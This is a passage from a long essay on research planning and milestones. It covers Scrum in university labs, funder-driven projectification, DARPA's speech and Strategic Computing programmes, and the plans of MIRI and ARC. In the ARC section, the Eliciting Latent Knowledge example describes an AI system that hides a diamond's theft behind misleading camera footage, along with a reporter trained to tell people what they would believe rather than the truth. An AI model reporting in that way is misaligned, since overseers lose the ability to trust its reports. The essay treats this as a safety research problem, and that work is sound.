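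CECAN had no dedicated training or outside coach. Regular stand-up meetings and end-of-sprint reviews never became routine, and researchers agreed on deadlines task by task. Only a minority were active on the boards, which became so numerous that some people found them hard to follow. The centre kept Scrum Masters, who in software teams run the process and remove obstacles. At CECAN, researchers filled this role and coordinated case studies by persuasion because they had no authority over colleagues at other universities.

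Much of the difficulty came from people working part-time and remotely. One publication project had about 12 interested people and no momentum until the organisers cut the group to three. But one of the centre's researchers also doubted that agile methods would help with theoretical projects. Senabre Hidalgo judged the adoption successful overall but questioned whether Scrum was the best agile method for a distributed centre. *Management of a Multidisciplinary Research Project* (Senabre Hidalgo, 2018) describes an earlier case, in which a partly distributed team tried agile methods for ten weeks. Its members thought that coordination had improved but agreed less about how useful the tools were.

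LabScrum stayed closer to the original Scrum method. Lisa May developed it in 2017 at the University of Oregon's Center for Translational Neuroscience, with advice from Scrum trainer Tamara Runyon. They tried it in one laboratory and then extended it to others. According to the abstract of *LabScrum* (May and Runyon, 2019), reproduced on ScienceGate's *graduate student training* page, members became more productive, shared more information and could see short- and long-term plans more clearly. The abstract gives no figures. May and Runyon were also describing their own method, and Runyon owns an agile consulting business.

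The Andrews Lab, which lists May's guide as further reading, reviews each sprint by asking what went well, what could be improved and what the group will commit to improving. These questions cover how the group works, so a group also needs to ask whether its research question still deserves its time. In a software company, the product owner decides what is worth building for the customer. A laboratory has no obvious equivalent of the customer. According to the Agile Alliance, an association that promotes these methods, students and other members often define the experiments, but the head of the laboratory has the final say on direction.

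### Earlier help, and who measured it

The most convincing benefit these groups report is that people who are stuck get help sooner. Hicks and Foster could usually tell that a student was in trouble after a couple of status meetings, instead of after a week or two. Other students often already knew the answer. During sprints, Gureckis had his students post their plans for the day, so everyone could see when someone had the same problem every morning. He could also tell from their task lists when a student had misunderstood what to do after a meeting.

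Zhang and colleagues built a research programme in which student teams worked in sprints, with help from mentors and other students. Between spring 2014 and winter 2016, 36 students, most of them undergraduates, led 18 projects and produced nine papers and extended abstracts. Each team recorded its tasks in a shared log. At the start of a sprint, mentors and other students asked how the team's plan served the research, what the alternatives were and whether the team could finish in time. Halfway through, the team reported what was blocking it.

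By the end, one professor was supervising 21 students on 13 projects in less than 12 hours a week, or under 35 minutes per student each week, though he spent considerably longer before paper deadlines. Over four quarters, students reported being helped 372 times, and in 89 per cent of these cases the helper was working on a different project. According to slides on Northwestern University's website, from a talk eleven years after the programme began, it had produced 30 papers and extended abstracts, and its founder had supported more than 70 professors elsewhere in using the model.

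Groups acted on what they learned at these checkpoints, whereas Sapolsky could not establish that PERT's users did. Hicks and Foster arranged a longer meeting when a student was stuck. In winter 2016, Zhang's teams edited their logs during 62 per cent of their weekly review meetings, though some of those edits may only have recorded progress or added a link. The changes groups made were mostly corrections within a project, and neither report gives a count of how often a review led a group to abandon one.

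Most of these authors were assessing their own method. Hicks and Foster surveyed 13 students after about 18 months. Eight of them had experienced the old arrangement and rated both it and SCORE on a five-point scale, and none rated SCORE lower on any question. The result is impressive, but the students were rating a method their own advisers had introduced and comparing it with their memory of an overloaded timetable. The typical rating rose by 2.5 points for contact with other students and by 0.5 for contact with the adviser.

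Zhang ran the programme being studied and selected its students by interview. He and his colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also mention that students on an honours thesis course at the same university seldom published, but call this comparison anecdotal. Senabre Hidalgo was more independent, although a fellowship from CECAN and its host university paid for the study. Groups that try Scrum and soon abandon it have little reason to write about it, so published reports probably make the method look more successful than it usually is.

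Even the favourable reports describe more benefit to supervision than to discovery. Gureckis's students asked to continue the sprints in later semesters and felt more connected to each other, but he describes the effect on productivity as mixed because some research "just doesn't lead to punching out a to-do list". Hicks and Foster's students wanted more help with generating ideas for new projects. The evidence supports using short, frequent checkpoints to notice trouble in a group, especially one with many inexperienced members. There is much weaker evidence that sprints produce better research, or that four experienced researchers who already share an office would gain as much.

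### Plans written for funders

A group that adopts Scrum voluntarily can drop the parts that don't work, but researchers have less choice when a funder asks for tasks, deliverables and dates. Scholars who study universities call the spread of such arrangements *projectification*, and several have interviewed researchers about how they cope.

For *The projectification of university research*, Fowler, Lindahl and Sköld (2015) interviewed 20 research staff in engineering, science and medicine at Uppsala University. Many accepted formal project management only in part. Specially appointed managers used its tools and vocabulary with funders and other outsiders, while the researchers kept working in more traditional ways behind the scenes. Much like the Navy's PERT charts, the formal plan kept outsiders satisfied. A funder who took it as a description of the research would be misled even if every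 report arrived on time, and the researchers gained little guidance from it.

Some of this may be ordinary dislike of paperwork, but Oili-Helena Ylijoki's interviews with Finnish academics suggest a more basic conflict. In *Projectification and Conflicting Temporalities in Academic Knowledge Production* (2016), she contrasts *project time*, which runs in a straight line to a fixed end, with *process time*, in which researchers may have to wait, go back or change direction. The deception team experienced both in one week, when its board followed project time but the discovery about answer lengths sent the work back to the dataset.

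A research group can satisfy a funder's timetable by proposing work that is already half done. Suppose that before applying for the grant, the deception team had shown that its probe worked on unfamiliar kinds of deception. It could then promise that result for month 14, deliver it on time and spend part of the money on its next idea. The funder would see a well-planned project, although the team had resolved the main uncertainty before the plan began. Established groups can do this because they can fund the early work from previous grants, but a new group has to state its real uncertainties in the application or choose a safer project.

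Franssen, Scholten and colleagues (2018) examined how funding affects that choice in *The Drawbacks of Project Funding for Epistemic Innovation*, comparing project grants with scientific prizes in eight case studies of high-performing Dutch research groups. Prize money was not tied to a project plan. Winners used it more flexibly as the work developed, and departed further from the usual methods and organisation of their fields. This agrees with the results for HHMI's scientists and has a similar weakness, since people who win large prizes may already be bolder or more secure than other researchers. Interviews can show that researchers avoid or disguise risky work, but not how much good research is lost as a result.

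### Short cycles, estimates and outside reports

Researchers who complain that "agile" methods stifle them may be objecting to the frequency of meetings, the estimates, or having outsiders watch. These have different drawbacks, and a group can often remove one and keep the others.

Short cycles make it harder to spend time on vague ideas. When one of Hicks and Foster's students had weekly goals, the student could set aside a day or two for thoughts that might lead to a new project. With three meetings a week, the same student felt a need to make constant progress on the current one. The professors insisted that exploring was a good thing to report, but the student thought that only senior members of the group would dare to report it. Longer gaps between meetings would help, as would Gureckis's pauses between sprints, but they would also let a struggling student go unnoticed for longer.

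SCORE used these short cycles without requiring anyone to estimate how long a task would take. Estimates take time to make, and they turn a guess into a commitment that people may feel bound to keep after the reason for it has gone. They are worth making when someone else depends on the date, for example when the team has booked time on a computing cluster or promised a probe to another laboratory. For the rest of the deception team's work, a time limit would do, because it caps the time spent on a task without requiring anyone to predict how long the answer will take.

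Reporting to outsiders causes trouble however often a group does it. The researchers in Uppsala could work without sprints and still keep a separate version of their plans for funders. Longer cycles or fewer estimates wouldn't change that, because the problem is what the funder might do with the information. A board that is useful inside a group can also stop being useful once a funder can see it. On Friday, the deception team's board showed 5 of 16 days' work done, three pointless tasks and no sign of the week's discovery. If the grant's renewal had depended on that board, the researcher who noticed the short answers would have had good reason to test the larger models first.

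## AI programmes run to milestones, 1971 to 1993

DARPA twice tied large AI programmes to targets set years ahead that outsiders could check. Its speech programme met its targets in 1976, and DARPA then declined to fund a successor. Under the Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran from 1983 to 1993, a driverless vehicle passed a series of demonstrations, and DARPA cancelled the vehicle project five months after the last one.

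### Targets for speech

In 1971 computers could recognise a few hundred words at best, and speakers had to pause between them. A study group led by Allen Newell, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, specified what a machine might do with continuous speech by 1976. The group thought the specification had a moderate chance of success, and DARPA made it the goal of a five-year programme called Speech Understanding Research. According to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an online history, the agency gave contracts to Carnegie Mellon, the research firm BBN and the System Development Corporation.

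Harpy, one of Carnegie Mellon's systems, was the only one to meet the specification:

| | Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Speakers | Many cooperative speakers, with slight tuning for each | Three men and two women, with about 20 training sentences each |
| Semantic error | Under 10% | 5% |
| Speed | A few times real time on a computer running 100 million instructions a second | 28 million instructions per second of speech |
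| Language | Artificial grammar, narrow task | Requests for documents, with about 33 possible next words on average |

A semantic error means acting on the wrong request, so Harpy could misrecognize a word without making a semantic error if it still found the right documents.

Harpy met DARPA's speed target because the specification assumed a much faster computer than the one Harpy ran on. Harpy's computer took about 80 seconds to process one second of speech, so a three-second request took four minutes. But that computer ran only about 0.35 million instructions a second, so each second of speech required about 28 million instructions (80 × 0.35 million). The computer in the specification could run those in 0.28 seconds. Few laboratories had such a machine in 1976, so the system was too slow to use.

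Harpy's builders combined every sentence the grammar allowed and the common pronunciations of each word into one large network of sounds. To understand a request, the program looked for the path through the network that best matched the recording. It followed many paths at once and dropped any that fell well behind the best one, a method called beam search.

Nobody had planned the steps that led to this design. Because so much was unknown, the Carnegie Mellon researchers built several systems that they expected to throw away, and in each they ignored some parts of the problem so that they could study others. They later thought this approach was perhaps the most important reason for their success. DARPA had set the goal and the deadline, but the researchers were free to choose and discard the intermediate steps.

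### What the specification left open

The main dispute was about the grammar. Dennis Klatt, a speech scientist at MIT, compared the four finished systems in a 1977 review. Harpy understood 95 per cent of its test sentences, while BBN's system, HWIM, understood only 44 per cent. But HWIM's grammar allowed an average of 196 possible next words, compared with 33 for Harpy's, so a five-word sentence had roughly 7,400 times as many possibilities. The two systems had similar vocabularies, so vocabulary size, the most memorable number in the specification, did not reflect most of the difference in difficulty.

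Carnegie Mellon had kept to the specification, which asked for an artificial grammar and set no minimum for its difficulty. But the result gave DARPA little idea of how well the system would perform with a looser grammar. In a small test of Hearsay-II, Carnegie Mellon's other system, errors rose from 9 to 26 per cent when the average number of words that could come next went from 33 to 46. The 95 per cent target in the deception project would have the same problem unless the funder specified how varied the deceptions had to be.

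Critics also thought that Harpy's builders had avoided the interesting problem. Many researchers had hoped to learn how a machine could combine knowledge of sounds, grammar and meaning as it listened. The builders had instead put most of that knowledge into the network beforehand, and nobody could list every sentence of ordinary English in the same way. However, later speech recognisers also used beam search through networks of sounds.

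DARPA did not fund the follow-on programme that the researchers wanted, and later accounts give different reasons. One is that officials thought the narrow grammar made the success hollow. Another is that they had expected a system a pilot could talk to. George Heilmeier, who was then running the agency, also wanted AI research to have clear military uses. Any of these could explain the decision, but none involves a target that Harpy missed. The specification set out what the researchers should deliver but didn't commit DARPA to any action if they delivered it.

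According to KubeDojo, the programme manager Charles Wayne restarted American funding for speech research in the mid-1980s and based it on shared evaluation, in which competing groups take the same test. That makes it harder for a group to do well by choosing an easier task. The Good Science Project reports that by 1987 a Carnegie Mellon system could recognise 1,000 words in real time with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

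### Putting dates on breakthroughs

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office in the early 1980s, wanted a large new programme of basic computing research. He believed that it would lead to useful applications, but that nobody could predict which ones or when. He compared the demand for such predictions to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark, before they set out, what they would find. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper (not the Robert Cooper who developed stage-gate planning), thought Congress would fund only named applications with dates.

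The fullest account of what followed is *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002). DARPA commissioned the history but later withdrew its support. Roland and Shiman interviewed many of the people involved but never had full access to DARPA's records. They describe how Kahn and Cooper ended up picturing the programme differently. Kahn pictured a pyramid, with microchips at the bottom, then new kinds of computer, then AI, and applications near the top. Cooper used a chart of timelines, rather like a PERT chart, on which the lower layers advanced year by year until they produced military systems.

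Cooper had the plan rewritten while Kahn was in hospital in September 1983, and afterwards pressed him to supply the dates. Kahn asked experts around the country where their fields could be in five or ten years with enough money, and told them to be ambitious but realistic. Most of them already belonged to DARPA's research community. The planners then fitted the answers together so that each advance would be ready when another layer needed it. The dates were therefore forecasts that depended on funding, made by people who could expect to receive some of it.

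The Autonomous Land Vehicle shows how far the planners were extrapolating. Their example was an unmanned scout that could travel 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 km/h, find its own way, avoid obstacles and report what it saw. They worked out what its computers would have to do:

| | Available in 1983 | Needed for the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions | About 2,000 | About 6,500 |
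| Rules applied per second | 50–100 | 7,000 |
| Instructions per second for vision | 30–40 million | 10–100 billion |

The vision computers had to be between 250 and 3,300 times faster, use less than a kilowatt of power and fit into the vehicle. Such computers still wouldn't be enough unless researchers also worked out how to make them recognise a road, a ditch or a tree.

Clinton Kelly, who managed the applications, set the vehicle's milestones in a similar way. He and a colleague asked vision researchers for a reasonable schedule. Kelly thought their answers too cautious and, as he recalled, "added twenty percent". The researchers objected, and the two sides settled on a compromise that Kelly still considered too easy and the researchers considered too hard. Kelly wanted the pressure to advance the research, but the final dates reflected a negotiation as well as the researchers' estimates,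 so a missed date would have been hard to interpret.

A July 1983 draft of the plan admitted that success would depend on technological breakthroughs. Roland and Shiman point out the contradiction in scheduling breakthroughs. If an application's managers could rely on a result by a given year, the research could hardly be very adventurous. If they couldn't, they needed another way to build the system, probably with equipment they could already buy.

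### What happened when a layer was late

The vehicle's delays began with its contracts. DARPA hired the aerospace company Martin Marietta to build it in August 1984, but the universities and firms that were supposed to supply its vision software got their contracts later, most of them between January and August 1985 and some only in 1986. Meanwhile, in May 1985, DARPA added an extra demonstration, possibly to coincide with budget hearings in Congress. The vision research was therefore just starting when the vehicle had to perform.

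Martin Marietta bought most of its components off the shelf. The vehicle, a white box on eight wheels that was ten feet high, carried a commercial image processor and several computers much like ordinary PCs. The University of Maryland supplied road-following software that it already had under development. The company passed its demonstrations with this equipment and later improvements to it:

| Date | Required | Achieved |
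|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | Follow about 1 km of mostly straight road, using vision for at least 75% of the way | 1,016 metres at about 3.5 km/h, using vision for 86% of the way |
| November 1985 | Up to 10 km/h on straight road and 3 km/h round a sharp curve, using vision throughout | Passed |
| November 1987 | Reach 20 km/h and average 10 km/h | Reached 20 km/h and averaged 14 km/h |

In the summer of 1987, using software from the aerospace company Hughes, the vehicle planned a route across open country and drove it, avoiding bushes, gullies and rocks. Roland and Shiman describe this as a first for an autonomous vehicle. Later that year the vehicle also steered around plastic dustbins at up to 8 km/h. It was still far short of the goal of crossing 50 kilometres of rough ground at 60 km/h.

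Depending on progress in another layer, in this case computer hardware, could also work, at least for a while, as it did for the Pilot's Associate, a planned electronic assistant for fighter pilots. In a test in March 1988, its software took 180 minutes to complete calculations that a pilot would have needed within 30. According to the Good Science Project, the managers didn't consider this a delay because they expected much faster computers by about 1990, and computing power did advance roughly as they had hoped. It is easier to estimate how much faster a computer will be in two years than when somebody will work out how to make it see. Faster computers weren't enough, though, and the project ended before pilots could use the assistant in combat.

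### The tyranny of the demonstration

Roland and Shiman use this phrase to describe how the schedule affected Martin Marietta's work. Each demonstration required the vehicle to reach a particular speed on a particular road, in front of people whose opinion affected the programme's budget. The company's engineers spent their time on whatever would make the next run succeed. They avoided experimental software because it might fail in public, even though the vehicle was meant for researchers to test such software.

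The road-following programs show the difference between passing a demonstration and solving the problem. Maryland's original method worked in the laboratory, but on the road it sometimes calculated that the road had folded back underneath itself. Its replacement assumed that the ground was perfectly flat, which made it fast but less accurate, and it failed on slopes. Another program could handle hills but not curves, and one that could handle both was too slow for the vehicle's computers. Dirt, shadows and low autumn sun also caused errors, so the system might find the edge of the road one day and miss it the next.

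The engineers had expected to find one general method for following roads, and were learning something useful: each method worked only in certain conditions. Under a question milestone, such as "In which conditions does road-following fail, and why?", this finding would have counted as a result. The demonstrations instead gave the engineers a reason to choose the flat-earth program if the test road was flat enough. A program for avoiding obstacles was so specialised that its developers couldn't test it in a car park.

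Preparing for demonstrations also took up the vehicle's time. In the two months before the June 1986 demonstration, Martin Marietta ran more than 400 tests, 60 of them over the whole track. University researchers found it hard to get a turn, and their software needed a good deal of extra work to run on the company's computers. The speed targets also led the company to neglect research that was better done slowly, such as finding the best way to divide an image into road and surroundings.

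Martin Marietta's vehicle drove at 20 km/h, and its engineers did what their contract required. The company had no need to make its results look better than they were, unlike the entrepreneur in Cornelli and Yosha's model. But DARPA had chosen a measure that the engineers could improve without getting much closer to a vehicle that could drive itself over unfamiliar ground.

Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's AI research, had foreseen some of this and supported a separate vehicle at Carnegie Mellon. Researchers there converted a Chevrolet van into Navlab and rode inside it with their computers. In early tests Navlab moved at 10 centimetres a second, about a tenth as fast as Martin Marietta's vehicle at its first demonstration, so a reviewer who compared their speeds would have cancelled Navlab.

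On 6 November 1987, the day after the last successful demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers visited Martin Marietta's site. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised the company but called the programme "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the remaining milestones and offered the vehicle to researchers as a shared test bed. Few of them wanted it, running it would have cost $3–4 million a year, and the army had shown little interest. DARPA cancelled the programme in April 1988.

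The checkpoint people acted on was therefore the panel's review rather than the demonstration. The panel could ask whether the milestones were worth meeting, which nobody could learn from the vehicle's performance on the test track. Kanade wasn't a neutral judge, since his university ran the rival vehicle, but the engineers' own difficulties support his criticism.

### Forecast, coordination and sales pitch

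The Strategic Computing plan had several purposes and did better at some than at others. It is therefore too simple to treat the programme, as people often do, as a warning against promising breakthroughs by a certain date or as a failure that paid off later in driverless cars.

The plan's forecasts were uneven. Roland and Shiman conclude that speech recognition and language programs met or exceeded its goals, while vision and expert systems, which had seemed the most promising, were the greatest disappointments. The experts had misjudged both which fields were ready and how long the work would take. DARPA's chart also included no probabilities, although an application that needs several advances at once is much less likely to be on time than any single advance. If four advances each have a 70 per cent chance of arriving by their date, and the chances are independent, there is only a 24 per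 cent chance that all four will be on time.

The plan mostly failed as a means of coordination. It set dates for passing results from one layer to the next but gave no procedure for doing so. In 1985 Ohlander drafted a procedure under which a single contractor in each field would set common standards and combine everyone's software. DARPA's managers followed some of it but never formally adopted it. Carnegie Mellon, which had this job for vision, eventually found it easier to write the software it needed than to adapt other people's.

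The chart was only partly to blame for this. Five DARPA offices shared the programme with nobody formally in charge, most of its founders had left by the end of 1985, and budget cuts followed. Software and a new parallel computer from the research layers did begin to reach Martin Marietta in 1986 and 1987, shortly before DARPA gave up on the vehicle, so the same plan might have achieved more under patient management.

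The navy's part of the programme went better. Developers built planning software for the Pacific Fleet in a room near its headquarters in Hawaii, using the same data that the headquarters received. Officers tried each version and told the developers what was wrong with it, and the developers changed it. Roland and Shiman call this the most successful of the original applications. It needed no breakthrough in computer vision, but it also had frequent checkpoints with people who wanted to use the result.

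The plan succeeded in winning funds. According to the Good Science Project, Kahn's open-ended version could not be sold in Washington, and the pitch that succeeded centred on Cooper's three applications. The programme spent about $1 billion over eleven years, according to DARPA's accounts. Roland and Shiman suspect that it was always "a triumph of packaging over substance", but they also judge that it probably spent the money as effectively as any government research programme.

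The promise of a driverless vehicle burdened the programme with demonstrations without making DARPA accountable for the result. By the late 1980s, managers could see that they would achieve neither Cooper's applications nor Kahn's broad base of machine intelligence, and they shifted the effort towards faster computers for scientific work. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, noticed the change in 1993, but Congress never asked for a full account of what had happened to the original goals.

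This work is indirectly linked to today's driverless cars. Carnegie Mellon went on improving Navlab after 1988, later with money from another DARPA programme. Navlab's successor drove at up to 100 km/h on a highway with the help of neural networks, which learn from examples. The planners of Strategic Computing had largely dismissed neural networks, which weren't on their chart. Ohlander had kept this line of work, the one that lasted, away from the demonstrations. Research elsewhere might also have led to driverless cars. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich drove a van at about 96 km/h on an empty stretch of autobahn.

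Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020), in *DARPA's Impact on AI*, write that the vehicle and the Pilot's Associate did not succeed, and give more credit to the agency's later Grand Challenge, a prize race for driverless cars over more than 130 miles of desert. The race was as public as any demonstration of the 1980s, but DARPA let the teams choose their own methods and intermediate steps. Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's team, recalls in the same article that no car lasted 30 minutes in 2004. DARPA under Tony Tether ended projects that missed a go/no-go milestone, but he held the race again the next year, and five cars finished.

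## Independent institutes working on the theory of AI safety

People who work on the theory of AI safety have no test as clear as the one in DARPA's race, where anyone could see whether a car had finished. That test allowed DARPA to let the teams choose their own methods. Safety theorists ask, for example, how a machine far more intelligent than its makers could reliably pursue the goals they intended, and nobody has such a machine to test an answer on. A few small groups have worked on such questions for years, and several have published their plans and their reasons for dropping them.

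### MIRI's early plans

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, which first aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had already set out a strategy in *The Plan to Singularity*. A note added after the Institute opened that July calls much of the document obsolete. The new timeline had three stages, in which a private team would build a "seed AI", a program able to improve its own design.

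The Institute gave up this plan because its goal was mistaken, not because a stage failed. According to Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), the founders had assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. When Yudkowsky first looked into the matter closely, he decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the Institute turned to *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Checking the engineering stages would not have exposed the mistake.

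The Singularity Institute's *Research Areas* (April 2011) still put most design and building of AI systems in a "Phase II", after the theory. The Institute's *Strategic Plan* (August 2011) mentions no phases. It calls for researchers to solve open problems in the theory of "Friendly AI" but sets no date for any of them. With another $500,000, the Institute would hire two more researchers. The other items that an outsider could check are mostly administrative, such as having five independent board members and publishing audited accounts, and the Institute could have met all of these output milestones without learning anything about AI.

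MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Strategic Plan 2011* also proposed handing courses in rational thinking to another organisation so that the Institute could concentrate on research. The Institute did both. It helped to start the Center for Applied Rationality, and in 2013 it changed its name and moved to full-time technical research. The plan is now marked as obsolete on its web page, partly because the Institute had carried it out.

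### An agenda with forecasts

In 2014, MIRI published its first technical agenda, on what it called agent foundations. In the introduction, reproduced in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, MIRI argues that theoretical work done now will make it easier to design aligned systems later. One problem on the agenda is *logical uncertainty*. Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who already knows every consequence of what it knows, so it can't represent doubt about the billionth digit of π. A real computer may have to act before it has worked the digit out. MIRI asked what probabilities such a reasoner should assign.

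Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director at the time, also forecast how much progress MIRI would make in each area every year, from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) compares his forecasts with the scores that MIRI later gave itself:

| Area | 2015: forecast, score | 2016: forecast, score | 2017: forecast, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about mathematics, and about a world that contains the reasoner | 3, 5 | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |
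| Decision theory | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Reasoning about systems more capable than oneself | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
| Tolerance of design errors | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Specifying what a system should value | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

Soares's forecasts missed by 0.93 points on average. Forecasting a 3 every time would have missed by 1.13, so his knowledge of the research helped only a little. The scores are not very reliable, since MIRI graded its own work and never said what result would count as "modest".

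In 2018 MIRI merged the last three areas into one. Under the new grouping, six of nine forecasts were exactly right, compared with eight of fifteen under the old one. MIRI warned that the new result looked better than it was, because errors in opposite directions had cancelled out. The scores also left out research that MIRI didn't expect to publish soon, which was about to become most of its work.

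### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, tried to judge the same research. MIRI supplied five recent papers and results that it thought noteworthy. Four technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote reviews. A programme officer, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers' discussion suggested that an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce about as much in one to three years. The advisers also strongly agreed that the research agenda was especially unlikely to make AI safer if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's language models. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years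 that it had considered. It said it probably wouldn't keep renewing the grant two or three years later without a stronger case for the research.

Open Philanthropy asked Soares to predict the reviews before they came in, and his forecasts appear in Soares (2016), *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. He gave a paper called "Inductive Coherence" a 20 per cent chance of being called good by an external reviewer, 60 per cent for "meh" and 20 per cent for bad. He gave "Asymptotic Convergence" an 8 per cent chance of "good". Reviewers were unenthusiastic about both. He gave a third paper, about computer programs that reason about proofs, only a 10 per cent chance of a good verdict, but its external reviewer was impressed. He also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the "Asymptotic Convergence" result incorrect. One reviewer found gaps in its main proof,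 and MIRI published clarifications.

MIRI had warned that, without much longer discussion, reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. If so, poor reviews are weak evidence of bad work. For example, if reviewers dislike 80 per cent of good theoretical work and 90 per cent of bad work, a funder who initially sees a 50 per cent chance that MIRI's work is good should lower that only to 47 per cent after a poor review. However, a group that had achieved nothing could give the same warning, and Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative to asking experts.

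Later events supported MIRI's defence of two papers, "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence". "Inductive Coherence" gave a method for assigning probabilities that respect logical relations, so that two statements known to exclude each other can't both be likely. "Asymptotic Convergence" dealt with patterns, such as the tendency of each digit to turn up equally often in π. The simple methods for these two tasks were incompatible. MIRI (2016) replied that the papers had led directly to *logical induction*, a more general method that does both. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because a highly regarded machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very favourably.

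The first reviewers had therefore undervalued two intermediate steps by judging each as a separate paper. They may still have been right about safety. Most of Open Philanthropy's advisers remained sceptical in 2017, and deep learning still produces the most capable AI systems.

### The unpublished research

In 2015 MIRI said it would like to try several research programmes once it could support a larger team, and *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) announced that MIRI was starting to do so. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) described the main aim as replacing gradient descent, which trains a neural network through many small corrections. MIRI wanted an equally general method whose products people could understand from the start.

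Soares measured progress by *deconfusion*, which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. At ten, he was puzzled that eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and he thought the best mathematicians of 1700 had been just as confused. At twenty, he was no longer puzzled, because he had learned the clearer concepts that later mathematicians such as Georg Cantor worked out. The example shows that deconfusion is real progress but is easiest to recognise afterwards. Soares acknowledged that, for the moment, MIRI could offer mostly abstract arguments that it was becoming less confused, with few demonstrations.

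MIRI decided to keep most new results private. It worried that an insight into alignment might help others build dangerous AI sooner, and its researchers reported thinking more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private. Soares accepted that donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support.

Soares wrote in November 2018 that nobody involved in MIRI's project expected it to end soon. A year later, MIRI reported "steady progress" but disappointing concrete results. In December 2020, Soares announced in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue it as their main work. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) explained that the project had made less concrete progress than expected.

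Soares thought the work was moving too slowly, given how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks, might arrive. But he couldn't say whether the theory was wrong, the problem too hard or the execution poor. Each explanation called for a different response, and some staff tried to rescue the research while others left or turned to new experiments. No funder had forced the decision, and MIRI could easily have continued, since Open Philanthropy had given it $4.38 million that year.

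After two years of looking for better plans, MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities in 2023. Bourgon announced the change in January 2024 and gave three reasons for it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of MIRI's staff had expected. Hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time had declined. Politicians and the public had also taken warnings of extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted, and an article by Yudkowsky was the most-read page on *TIME*'s website for a week. One colleague disagreed, arguing that research remained MIRI's greater strength.

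Of these changes of course, the 2020 reversal depended most clearly on the results of MIRI's own research, and MIRI judged those results by whether its two leaders still had hope. Each change may have been right, but outsiders couldn't have predicted from the published plans what would make MIRI stop.

### ARC's counterexamples

Paul Christiano, the adviser Open Philanthropy had found most optimistic about MIRI's work, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. ARC's early method was to propose an algorithm that might solve a safety problem and then look for a situation where it would fail. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu demonstrated this method in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) as a game between a "builder" and a "breaker".

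In their example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what the security cameras will show. A thief could put a picture of the diamond in front of a camera. The system might know that the diamond has gone, although the video looks normal. The builder therefore wants to train a second program, a reporter, to answer questions with what the system knows:

- The builder suggests training the reporter on cases where people know the right answer. The breaker replies that the reporter might learn to say what a person watching the video would believe. Its answers would be correct in training and wrong whenever the video fooled people.
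- The builder suggests penalising reporters that need a lot of computing, since imitating a person's beliefs should take more work than reading off the truth. The breaker imagines a system that represents the world so differently from people that translating its knowledge takes even longer.

The builder then has to think of something else. This makes a routine of Steinhardt's advice to try to disprove ideas early. Each round can take a few hours with pen and paper instead of months of experiments. But a counterexample only has to be possible, so the method also rules out ideas that would usually work. Christiano accepted this because he wanted an approach that would work for AI systems nobody had seen yet.

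Each round of the game gives researchers a clear result, but they can't tell how many rounds remain. In early 2022 ARC invited the public to play. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 for the most useful ones, but none solved the problem.

### A network with 432 numbers

ARC has since adopted narrower problems. Eric Neyman, one of its researchers, wrote in late 2025 that its theoretical work was advancing faster than at any time since he first arrived in 2022, mostly because it now had a more specific goal. The goal is to predict a neural network's behaviour from its internal numbers more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. Neyman was assessing his own group, but other people can check whether it meets this goal.

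One test case in Jacob Hilton's *AlgZoo*, which ARC published in January 2026, is a tiny network that reads ten random numbers one at a time and then picks the second largest. It keeps 16 internal values, which it updates after each number. It has 432 adjustable weights: 16 for the incoming number, 16 × 16 = 256 for the update and 16 × 10 = 160 for the final answer. It answers correctly about 95 per cent of the time.

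The challenge is to calculate that success rate from the 432 weights. Anyone can estimate it by sampling. With 10,000 random lists, the typical error is √(0.95 × 0.05/10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points, and making the error ten times smaller takes a million lists. A successful method must do at least as well with the same computing. Its user would have to know how the network tracks the largest numbers and when it fails to. ARC believed it more or less fully understood a version with 32 weights, but it had failed with the 432-weight version.

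Random testing is a poor way to find rare failures. If an AI system does something disastrous once in a billion uses, it will pass a million random tests 99.9 per cent of the time. Someone who could calculate its behaviour from its weights might find the danger without waiting for it to happen. Solving ARC's problem would show that such a calculation is possible for one network too complicated to understand at a glance, but not that the method works for a language model with billions of weights. A method that depends on ranking ten numbers might be useless elsewhere.

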